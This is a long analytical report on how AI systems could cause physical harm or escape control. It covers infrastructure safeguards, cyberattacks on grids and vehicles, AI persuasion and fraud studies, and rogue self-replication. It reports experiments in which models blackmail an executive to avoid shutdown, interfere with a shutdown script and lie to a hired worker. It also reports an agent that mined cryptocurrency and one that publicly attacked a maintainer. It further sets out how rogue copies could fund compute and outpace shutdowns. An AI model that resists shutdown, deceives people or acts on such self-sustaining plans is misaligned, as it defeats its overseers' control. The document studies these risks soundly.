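Physical safeguards that no command can alter are the strongest barrier and the one that AI weakens least. A spring-loaded valve opens at the same pressure whatever the control system is doing. Many turbines have a mechanical device that cuts off the steam if they spin too fast, and some pumps can't be started remotely until an operator turns a switch by hand.

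On one run, a setting on the equipment itself blocked one of Booz Allen's models from starting a motor remotely. One controller also rejected a command to stop at first, although that protection was partly software.

Digital protection is more vulnerable. A protection relay or safety system may be separate from the controllers but still connected to a network so that engineers can adjust it. The intruders behind Triton reached a safety system through such a connection, and those in Poland disabled protection relays at two sites. The attack did not harm the Polish grid, but a fault at either site in the following hours could have damaged equipment that the relays would normally have protected.

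Even the best mechanical protection guards only against dangers that its designers foresaw, such as too much pressure, usually by stopping the machine. Stopping a boiler keeps it from bursting but leaves the households that depend on it without heat. Mechanical protection may also miss slow damage. A pump that switches on and off hundreds of times a day may stay within every safe limit and still wear out years early.

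Owners can weaken this barrier by replacing an old mechanical device with a digital one, which is easier to monitor and adjust. If they keep the mechanical device as well, an attacker has to defeat both.

### Running a plant by hand

In 2015, Ukrainian crews restored power within hours because their equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them. Staff at the smaller Polish plant also recovered quickly, although they did not yet know they were under attack.

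Many companies could not keep up manual operation for long. In a survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security workers, only 15% of respondents thought their organisation could fully sustain it for more than 48 hours. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, takes this figure from a report by the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group that campaigns for more spending on security. Some of the other 85% of respondents' organisations could presumably provide a reduced service for that long.

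An AI can't stop people from operating equipment by hand, but it could disable more equipment than they can quickly restore. Suppose a power company has ten crews, and each takes an hour to drive to a substation and restore it by hand. Thirty substations, roughly the number hit in the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, would take three hours. Six hundred would take sixty hours without breaks, and crews from neighbouring companies could not help if they had their own substations to restore.

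The crews also need to know what is wrong. In the Booz Allen test, a model identified that it could give operators false readings while sending commands to the machines. Operators who suspect this can check the gauges on the machines, but this takes time, and a plant with few staff may have nobody nearby. Manual operation is a strong protection against a local attack of a few hours, but a considerably weaker one against a wide attack lasting several days.

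### Switching off and breaking

Apart from Stuxnet, the attacks in the table mainly stopped equipment rather than breaking it. Operators can usually restart a stopped turbine once they have cleaned up its controllers, but a broken one needs parts or a replacement, and large transformers can take years to replace. An AI that gained control of a substation for an hour would therefore do much more harm if it could damage the transformer than if it could only open the breakers.

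An attacker can break large machines over a network. In 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending it commands, in a test for the American government. Germany's federal office for information security reported in 2014 that hackers had caused massive damage at a steelworks, where staff could not shut down a blast furnace properly. The steelworks case also shows that stopping some machines the wrong way can damage them. A furnace full of molten metal has to cool in a controlled way, whereas a pump can stop at almost any moment without harm.

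Attackers can also break the electronics and leave the machine intact, as they did at the Polish wind and solar farms. The farms kept generating power, but the grid companies couldn't control them remotely until someone repaired or replaced the damaged devices. Breaking the electronics takes far less skill than breaking a turbine. The attackers appear to have automated part of the attack, which helped them hit many sites on the same day.

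Stopping a machine can hurt people even if the machine isn't damaged. Residents of Lviv lost their heating in below-freezing temperatures, and a hospital depends on its backup generators as soon as the power fails. Most of this harm grows with the length of the outage, so safeguards that shorten outages, especially manual operation, matter as much as those that keep machines from breaking.

Many machines are hard to destroy through a network because their designers gave them no way to destroy themselves on command. An AI could damage others by working out harmful combinations of ordinary commands, but nobody has publicly shown an AI doing this to a large machine. Moving a robotic arm in a laboratory is good evidence that an AI can gain control of equipment, but much weaker evidence that it could wreck a power station.

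### Old equipment and remote control

Most of these barriers depend on the equipment sitting behind a firewall and running reasonably current software, and many smaller operators have neither. The IT Nerd reports that CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, has warned of attackers using AI-written scripts to attack industrial controllers through familiar weaknesses, such as outdated software and devices that anyone can reach from the internet.

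Owners often leave old equipment alone because, as Sabin explains, testing or upgrading an industrial system can interrupt the service it provides, and many water companies and manufacturers are short of staff and money. A controller might run for twenty years, long after its maker has stopped issuing patches. An AI would not need to be advanced to attack exposed equipment of this kind. Even a modest one could search for it continuously and try many sites at once.

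Industrial equipment can also fail when it receives unexpected data, so an unsuccessful attack may still disrupt a plant, and so may an agent that intends no harm. An agent searching as widely as the Anthropic research model that scanned about 9,000 targets could stop an industrial controller without recognising it, though no account suggests that this model came across one.

An intruder can reach more machinery when it is controlled remotely. Electricity once came from a small number of large, staffed plants, but more of it now comes from unstaffed wind and solar sites. CERT Polska found that companies commonly use the same accounts and passwords at many such sites, so an intruder who learns one password may be able to get into dozens.

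The Polish attack was still too small to cause a wide blackout. CERT Polska cites analyses showing that the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 sites had stopped generating at once. The grid that covers most of continental Europe keeps enough reserve power to withstand the sudden loss of about 3,000 megawatts, roughly the output of its two largest nuclear reactors. An attacker taking over wind farms one at a time would need a great many of them to exceed that.

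Solar power offers a shorter route, because panels feed electricity into the grid through devices called inverters, which manufacturers can often update over the internet. The largest manufacturers have each supplied Europe with inverters totaling far more than 3,000 megawatts. An intruder who took over one manufacturer's update system might be able to switch off enough of them to overwhelm the reserve. Regional operators could disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid, so even this would not necessarily black out the whole continent.

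### Connected vehicles and robots

Attacking a refinery takes knowledge of that particular plant, because no two are quite alike. This is less of a barrier with cars and robots, which manufacturers make in large, nearly identical batches. An attack that works on one car will probably work on thousands of the same model.

In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep while a journalist was driving it on an American highway. They could cut the engine's power and, at low speed, disable the brakes. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles to fix the flaw. In 2023 Tesla recalled about two million American cars and changed their driver-assistance software with an update over the internet. An intruder who controlled a carmaker's update system could use it to harm a similar number of cars, much as CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed its customers'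 computers.

Such an intruder would face several obstacles. Carmakers digitally sign their updates, and cars reject any without a valid signature, so the intruder would have to steal or misuse the carmaker's signing keys. Many manufacturers release updates in stages and could stop a harmful one after the first cars failed. Most cars also have a driver and a mechanical connection between the brake pedal and the brakes that works without software. However, some newer designs replace that connection with electronics, and driverless taxis have nobody in the driver's seat.

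Driverless cars generally stop when something goes wrong, which protects passengers but can block a street. When a power failure knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service. An attacker who stopped a whole fleet at rush hour could delay ambulances and fire engines without crashing any cars. The harm would be widespread but mostly brief, because tow trucks could clear the roads within hours or days.

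An attacker may be able to direct vehicles without taking control of them. In September 2022, hackers caused a traffic jam in Moscow by sending false orders to the taxi service Yandex, which sent dozens of cars to the same address. The drivers did the physical work, as a warehouse worker would if an AI placed an online order.

Most industrial robots are less useful to an attacker because factories bolt them to the floor, often inside cages that cut the power when someone opens the door. A hijacked robot could injure a worker or ruin products, but it could not leave its spot. Mobile robots have a wider range. In 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw in several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree that could let one infected robot infect others within wireless range.

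The harm mobile robots can do is still limited by their strength, their battery life and how many are nearby. A small humanoid that runs for about two hours could hurt someone or damage a room, but its owner could lock it in or wait for the battery to run out. A hijacked lorry is far more dangerous. The risk from connected machines therefore depends less on their number than on their weight, their speed and whether someone nearby can stop them without using the network.

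## Persuading, deceiving and paying people

A network-only AI could get people to act by persuading, deceiving or paying them. Persuasion takes a lot of the listener's attention, and its effect usually fades. A paid worker doesn't have to believe anything, and a deception has to work only once. For example, hackers sent taxi drivers to one address in Moscow, and the drivers didn't know they were helping to block a road.

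### Changing minds in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In them, 76,977 British adults chatted with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start.

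Models persuaded people largely by giving facts, or claims that sounded like facts. Models told to provide information were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving a model personal details about the participant increased persuasion by less than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. An AI therefore seems to gain little in a political argument from knowing a voter's age, party or background.

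A study in *Nature* tested the same kind of conversation before real elections. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in earlier elections. A chatbot supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him, or 2.3 according to Science in Poland. Opposition voters moved about 10 points in Canada and Poland, where roughly one respondent in ten changed their voting intention, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). Americans may have been harder to move because they already had firm opinions of two familiar candidates. All the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), and nobody checked how they voted.

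Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because psychologists long thought that evidence hardly affects people who believe in them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), 2,190 believers discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, and their belief in it fell by about 20%. The journal *Science* has since issued a formal warning about the paper, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, because the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and the public dataset contained stray rows. The researchers say a corrected analysis gives much the same results, and *Science* is checking it.

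Newer experiments by the same team make it unlikely that the effect came from those errors. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested 2,193 people and removed possible causes one at a time. The AI still reduced belief when it announced that it was trying to persuade, when its answers were half as long, and when it sent a single message instead of holding a conversation. The effect weakened substantially only when the AI was not allowed to use facts and arguments.

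The same method can also spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory discussed it with a version of GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards. Their belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily. Telling it to use only accurate information cut the increase in belief by about two thirds, and a later model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused the task. Neither the instruction nor the refusals would restrain someone using an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

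Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised with the cause. Signing a petition is quick and safe, so the result provides little evidence about whether an AI could talk someone into a demanding, risky or criminal act.

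### How long the effects last and how accurate the claims are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up, conducted five to ten months after participants' conversations.

| Experiment | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| British political issues, 2025 | About 9 points on average | 36–42% of the effect left after a month (GPT-4o) |
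| US presidential candidates, 2024 | 2–3 points | About a third left after a month |
| Conspiracy theories, 2024 | Belief down by about 20% | Still present after two months |
| British political issues, 2026 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months |
| Donations to charity, 2026 | 21 pence more from a £1 bonus | No detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months |

The US figures come from Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Most of the effect on political opinions disappears, but a vote cast or a payment made on the day of the conversation still counts. An AI would therefore gain much more from persuading people just before a decision than from trying to change society's opinions slowly, unless it could keep talking to them.

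AI also tends to be less accurate when it is more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But when they told a recent version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. In the later experiments with human experts, people who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had lied.

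Chatbots that aren't trying to persuade anyone seem less harmful. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) suggests that British people's growing use of chatbots for political information may not spread more false beliefs. But McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that some chatbots gave Americans wrong information about voting before the November 2026 elections.

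### From a paid survey to a whole electorate

An AI can persuade only the people who talk to it. In an election with 10 million voters, 200,000 people (2%) might have a long political conversation with a persuasive AI. If those conversations move 5% of them to the AI's candidate, the candidate gains 10,000 votes, or 0.1 percentage points of the total. If all those votes come from a single rival, the gap between the two changes by 0.2 points. Most elections are not that close, but in 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

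*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured how much a chatbot persuades people in more ordinary use. In the study, 3,160 Americans first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot built for the research. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month moved about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which could easily have been chance. A broader set of questions showed a real but very small effect. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

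The secret version failed partly because the subject rarely came up. Four in ten people in the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about the economy. The mentions were also brief, and people who saw more of them were no more persuaded. Users rated this chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company could give stronger instructions or train a model for the purpose, but Velez and colleagues expect that users and outside auditors would then detect the bias more easily.

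An AI acting on its own would start without users, so it would have to message strangers or post where people already read. American political campaigns have begun using AI to text voters, sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Covert posting can also persuade people in the right place. In 2025, the moderators of the Reddit forum Change My View revealed that researchers linked to the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there. Members credited the AI accounts with changing their views more than 100 times. But people go to that forum to hear arguments against their own opinions, and few other places offer such a willing audience.

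### Deceiving someone into one act

A fraudster needs to convince far fewer people than a politician does. If one person in a thousand believes a false message sent to a million people, public opinion hardly changes, but a fraudster who sent it could have a thousand victims. An attacker may need to deceive only one employee to get into a company's network.

The best-known case of fraud by cloned video happened in Hong Kong in early 2024. An employee of the engineering company Arup received an email about a secret transaction and suspected a scam, but a video call with deepfakes of the company's finance chief and other colleagues reassured him. He made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about $25 million, and discovered the fraud when he checked with head office.

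A similar attempt on Ferrari failed that July. An executive became suspicious of a caller who sounded like the chief executive, and the caller hung up when asked which book the chief executive had recommended to him a few days earlier. In 2025 someone used AI to imitate Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages to three foreign ministers and two American politicians. American officials said the attempts failed.

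The executive at Ferrari was right to ask a question instead of relying on the voice he heard. In a 2025 University of California, Berkeley study, listeners judged a cloned voice and the real one to be the same person about 80% of the time. Seeing or hearing someone is therefore much weaker proof of identity than it used to be, but calling back on a known number still works, as does requiring a second person to approve large payments.

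AI can also write deceptive emails about as well as experienced people. In late 2024, researchers led by Fred Heiding at Harvard sent test emails to 101 volunteers. When an AI researched the recipients and wrote each a personal message, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for messages by human experts. An ordinary mass email got 12% to click. In a 2025 test with the news agency Reuters, about 11% of 108 older volunteers clicked on emails that commercial chatbots had written. Hoxhunt, which sells training against such emails, reported that year that its AI had become 24% more effective than its human experts, after being 31% less effective in 2023. Personalizing the message matters more in these emails than in political argument, probably because the reader has to believe that the message is meant for them.

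Someone who clicks a link may still lose nothing, because a bank may stop the payment or security software may block the page. Longer deceptions get closer to real harm. In a study published in December 2025, 22 people exchanged messages for a week with partners who, unknown to them, were either people or AI. When the partner then asked them to install a harmless app, 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but the result suggests that an AI can build trust over several days.

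People chose the goal in all these frauds and tests. The clearest case of an AI agent choosing to deceive outsiders is still the one at AISI, in which an agent used invented identities to try to pressure a software maintainer and failed.

### Blackmail

An AI that has stolen or read somebody's secrets could threaten to reveal them. In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment with 16 models from several developers. Each model managed email at a fictional company and learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

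These percentages don't predict how often an AI would blackmail a real person. Anthropic designed the story to leave few other ways to avoid the shutdown and placed the secret where the model would find it. At the time, Anthropic knew of no real case. A model might also have treated the story as fiction, but Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive more often when it wrote that the situation seemed real (55% of runs) than when it wrote that the situation was probably a test (6.5%). According to Anthropic, newer Claude models almost never resort to blackmail in this experiment. This is only moderately reassuring, because they are also better at recognising tests.

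A milder case occurred outside a laboratory in February 2026, when Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent. The agent researched him and published an article accusing him of prejudice against AI. He did not change his decision, and the agent later posted an apology. The agent had no secret to use against him, and he could explain publicly what had happened.

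Criminals already use AI for extortion. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, decide how much to demand and write the threats. An earlier case without AI gives some idea of how often mass blackmail succeeds. In 2020 a hacker threatened to publish the therapy notes of patients at Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics. A court later convicted him of attempting to blackmail more than 20,000 of them and of getting money from 20, or about one in a thousand. The other patients suffered anyway, because the notes had already appeared online.

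### Hiring people for physical work

Paying somebody is the simplest way for an AI to get a physical job done. The most famous example is a 2023 test of GPT-4, done before OpenAI released it. Testers from the group that became METR had the model ask a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked jokingly whether it was a robot. GPT-4 answered that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle, which is good evidence that the model could invent a useful lie. But the testers had pointed the model towards TaskRabbit, and one of them operated the website for it, so the test is weak evidence that it could hire anyone by itself.

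Agents have since done much more of the work themselves. In April 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put an agent running on a Claude model in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The agent found painters online, told them over the phone what to do, paid them and left a review. It also advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and chose two people to run the shop. Andon Labs had signed the lease, provided the money and formally employed the staff, so the agent's hiring still depended on a legal identity supplied by people.

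A website called RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets agents hire people directly. According to the site, hundreds of thousands of people soon offered their services. There was little for them to do, because the site lacked agents with money and a reason to spend it. A reporter for *Wired* who signed up earned nothing in his first two days, and the jobs he found were mostly publicity for AI companies.

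None of these jobs was harmful. The closest evidence on harmful jobs comes from human recruiters. In March 2024, a British man arranged for a warehouse in London to be set on fire because it held supplies for Ukraine. He was taking orders over Telegram from an account linked to Wagner, a Russian mercenary group. The attackers did it for money. An AI could in principle send the same messages, so paying strangers to commit serious crimes is possible over a network, but it is unreliable. In this case, the police caught the group, and courts sent its members to prison.

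An AI trying to hire people would face several checks. Job sites and banks ask customers to prove their identity, although a stolen account or cryptocurrency can get around this. Suppliers of dangerous goods often check who is buying and why. Workers can refuse or report a job that looks wrong, but this helps only if they can see the harm, and a courier delivering a sealed parcel has little reason to be suspicious. These checks therefore work best against conspicuous crimes and purchases of expensive or regulated goods, and hardly at all against ordinary errands.

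### Emotional dependence

Some people become so attached to a chatbot that they may follow its requests without being persuaded or paid. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it in a given week. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people. The estimate depends on how OpenAI defines and detects such attachment, and it doesn't show how many of these people would carry out a harmful request.

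In early 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week experiment with nearly 1,000 people. Those who used ChatGPT most each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

Users' attachment to a chatbot has already influenced a company's decisions. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI made the model available again to paying customers. Nobody has shown that the model encouraged them to protest. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT the following February despite further protests, so their attachment only delayed its removal.

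A user's attachment to a chatbot can also strengthen a dangerous idea. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion chatbot, which encouraged him when he described his plan. He was mentally ill and had thought of the plan himself, so the chatbot was at most one cause among several. But a company with millions of attached users will have some who are very vulnerable, and one model may give all of them similar encouragement.

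### Superhuman persuasion

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had explored the idea in 2002 by playing an AI locked in a computer and trying, by text alone, to talk another person into letting it out. He won three of his five known games. He never published the conversations, and the other players were volunteers with little at stake.

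Much better evidence now comes from the 2026 contest in which Hackenburg and colleagues had AI compete against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and against professional canvassers. On political issues, the AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. In the experiments with debaters and ordinary people, none of the 275 human persuaders reliably did better than the AI. The AI also raised more than three times as much extra money for charity as canvassers from a company that had collected for the same charity for years.

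In this sense AI persuasion is already superhuman, at least in writing, but its advantage came mostly from speed. The AI wrote nearly 300 words at a time and answered almost at once, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Just over half of the people who opposed the position the AI argued for still did not support it afterwards.

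Models will probably become only gradually more persuasive as they get larger. In the 2025 experiments, ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Training a model specifically to persuade can add more, and it made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. More people can therefore use persuasive AI, though its effect is not overwhelming.

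People can also learn some resistance. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an exercise in which participants play the part of a model in training. Afterwards, the odds that an AI would persuade them were 42% lower. Telling people that they are talking to an AI seems to help much less. Attention is a stronger limit on persuasion, as the eight-week experiment found. Checking a claim independently is the strongest, because even a convincing impersonator cannot answer a call to the real person's number.

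These limits are weaker for a few people in important positions. Someone who works with an AI every day gives it plenty of attention and may come to trust it. For some decisions, such as whether a model is safe to release or how to respond in a nuclear crisis, there may also be no known number to call to check what the AI says. Experiments so far have mostly tested short conversations between strangers about public issues. Nobody has measured how well an AI could persuade its own supervisors over months of doing useful work for them.

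## Keeping itself running: money, computing power and shutdown

An AI could need months to win a supervisor's trust or hire people for a large physical project. The agents behind the 2026 break-ins had much less time. They ran on computers that their developers or testers controlled, and could do nothing after their runs ended. An AI that kept operating after its owner wanted it stopped could try again after each failure, or return to a victim who had just repaired the damage. But it would have to replace everything its owner had provided.

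### What an AI needs to stay in operation

An AI outside its owner's control would need a copy of the model, computing power, income, and continued access to the services it uses. Each depends on equipment or a business that somebody else runs.

A copy of a model consists of its *weights*, the numbers that training has adjusted and that determine how the model responds. The weights of the largest models can fill terabytes. An agent that uses a closed model through a customer's account doesn't have the weights, so it stops working when the developer closes the account. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments improve the protection of weights, partly for this reason. Such protection doesn't help with open-weight models, which anyone can already download.

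An AI's weights can't run without *compute*, meaning specialised chips and the electricity to power them. Somebody owns each chip, pays for its power and replaces it when it fails. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that the most capable models may need special infrastructure and far more hardware than small ones, which would make a rogue version harder to sustain.

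Cloud companies charge for compute by the hour and cut off customers who don't pay, so the AI would need an income. It could use stolen compute without paying, but only until the owner noticed. It would also need an internet connection and accounts with hosting and payment companies, and any of those companies could close its account.

Cryptocurrency removes one of these dependencies, because no bank can freeze a wallet whose key the AI holds. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two technologies, uses the term "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents" for agents that nobody can shut down and that may hold such wallets. A wallet alone does not make an agent unstoppable, since the company that owns its server can still switch the server off.

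An AI could end up running without an owner because someone released it deliberately, because it escaped on its own initiative, or because someone was careless. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an organisation that believes it has shut down its agents while some copies continue to use resources and take actions in its name. Once such copies had spread across many companies' systems, no single party would have the authority to shut them all down.

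### METR's analysis in 2024

In November 2024, METR researchers Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, an analysis of AI agents that copy themselves. They described a process in which a model's weights leave its developer's control, and copies of the model then earn money and spend it on compute for more copies. If the copies avoid shutdown for long enough, they become numerous enough to do serious harm.

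The researchers looked for a step at which this process would have to fail and found none. For income, they estimated that 5% of the market for one common kind of email fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But a plan can usually fail even when every step is possible, so their finding doesn't show that the process would be likely to succeed.

There is disagreement about how large a population of rogue AI copies would become. The size matters because a few hundred copies might do about as much harm as a criminal gang, while millions would amount to a large skilled workforce. The population might stay small because AI companies own far more chips than a rogue AI could easily get, and because a larger operation is easier to notice. But chips are spread around the world, and nobody tracks all of them. Police have also found it hard to eliminate criminal networks completely,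 even when they could limit their size.

At the time this was mostly an argument about future models. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites METR's estimate that an AI would need to handle tasks that take a person weeks before it could replicate by itself. GPT-5, released in August 2025, succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR, the length of task that leading models could complete half the time had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, around August 2028. If it doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI later estimated for hacking tasks, it would get there a year earlier.

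### What tests have measured

AISI uses RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations it introduced in 2025, to test the separate skills involved. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were best at simplified versions of the early steps, obtaining money and compute, but struggled to set up a copy on the new machine and keep access to it.

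AISI thought these models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. For example, a model with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate itself in practice, or that it would try to without instructions.

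*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports what it calls the first end-to-end test of self-replication, in which 11 of 32 AI systems made a working copy of themselves. It concludes that AI has already passed a "red line". However, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that the copies ran on the same machine as the original. The AI didn't have to rent anything or earn money, and nobody was trying to stop it.

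*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses a stricter definition, counting only complete, working copies that an agent sets up on other machines without human supervision. In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported that models could break into computers and replicate. It suggests that even people with few resources may soon be able to release agents that spread this way. Replication by a rogue frontier model would be harder, according to the paper, because it would require extra hardware and access to the weights.

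There is less evidence about whether AIs are inclined to keep themselves running. In one of the tests in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, an agent has to keep a service available while an automatic process repeatedly shuts parts of it down. Copying itself would help with this task, so an agent might do it without any wish to survive. In 2025, the research group Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model interfered with a shutdown program in 7 of 100 runs despite being instructed to allow the shutdown. An Alibaba team also reported that an agent in training had used the team's chips to mine cryptocurrency without being asked. These two cases suggest that training can accidentally produce some of the relevant behaviour, but neither AI went on to support itself.

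The RepliBench scores come from models older than the ones that took over AISI's Zero Energy network in late 2026, so they probably understate what AI can now do. However, Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reports that METR's researchers did not think any of the models they studied in 2026 could hide evidence of going rogue on a large scale.

### Earning more than it costs

A population of AI copies that has to pay its own way can grow only if the average copy earns more than it costs to run. How fast it grows also depends on what a new copy costs and how many copies people shut down:

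monthly growth = (income − running cost) ÷ cost of starting a new copy − share shut down each month

As an invented example, suppose one copy of the AI needs eight rented chips at $2.50 an hour each, or $14,400 a month. It eventually runs out of money if it earns $14,000 a month, but has $1,600 left over each month if it earns $16,000. If starting a new copy costs $16,000, ten copies with that surplus can together pay for one more each month, so the population grows by 10% a month.

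If cloud companies and the police shut down 5% of the copies each month, growth falls to 5% a month, and the population takes about 14 months to double. If they shut down 15%, the population shrinks by 5% a month and halves in about the same time. The authorities can therefore reverse the growth without finding every copy, as long as they remove copies faster than the others can replace them, though getting rid of the last few would be much harder.

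Honest work is a poor source of this surplus because a rogue copy would compete with companies that legally rent out the same model or a better one. Competition pushes the price of such work down towards the cost of running the model, and many customers would prefer a supplier with a legal identity. Cheaper models would lower the rogue copy's costs but also its competitors' prices.

AI has also had mixed success running businesses. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month, and it lost money. Later versions did better, but they had the same kind of human backing as the agent in charge of the San Francisco shop.

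Crime could pay much more per hour, which is why METR's researchers used fraud in their estimate. But victims complain, and investigators can follow payments. Running on stolen chips would cost almost nothing, but it would give the chips' owner a reason to look for the intruder. A copy would probably earn little unless it did things that made it more likely to attract attention.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* suggests that a population of AI copies could get better at surviving through a kind of natural selection, because copies that earned more money or lasted longer would outnumber the rest. This requires the copies to differ, but copies of the same model start with identical weights, so at first they could differ only in their instructions, tools and stored notes. Selection would therefore probably be weak unless the copies could retrain themselves or switch to other models.

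### A forecast of 100,000 rogue copies

*Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario published in 2025, gave figures that people can now compare with events. It is a variation on *AI 2027*, a widely read story about rapid AI progress. In the scenario, a company develops the first AI in early 2026 that can replicate across the cloud, and an open model that can do the same follows about six months later. People release copies of the open model, some carelessly and others with money and instructions to spread. About 100,000 copies are running by November 2026 and about a million in early 2027.

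The scenario's author also guessed what the copies of November 2026 would be doing:

| Main purpose | Share of copies |
|---|---|
| Earning money | 70% |
| Cyberwarfare | 20% |
| Miscellaneous goals | 7% |
| Destruction | 3% |

November 2026 has passed, and nobody has reported anything close to the scenario. None of the year's well-documented incidents involved an AI that paid for its own compute outside anyone's control. Even the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers at OpenAI's expense. There is also no public sign of the scenario's worldwide effort to track down rogue AIs.

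Rogue copies could exist without any reports of them, since the most successful ones would go unnoticed. But 100,000 copies would be hard to miss. At the invented price above, they would occupy 800,000 chips and cost $1.44 billion a month, or $180 million if each copy needed only one chip. Either someone would have lost that money, or the companies renting out the chips would be wondering who their customers were.

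The implied growth was also very fast. If people had released 1,000 copies in mid-2026, the population would have had to multiply by about 2.5 every month to reach 100,000 by November. At that rate, each copy in the invented example would need a monthly surplus of about $24,000 instead of $1,600. A larger initial release would have needed less growth, but people would then have supplied most of the money.

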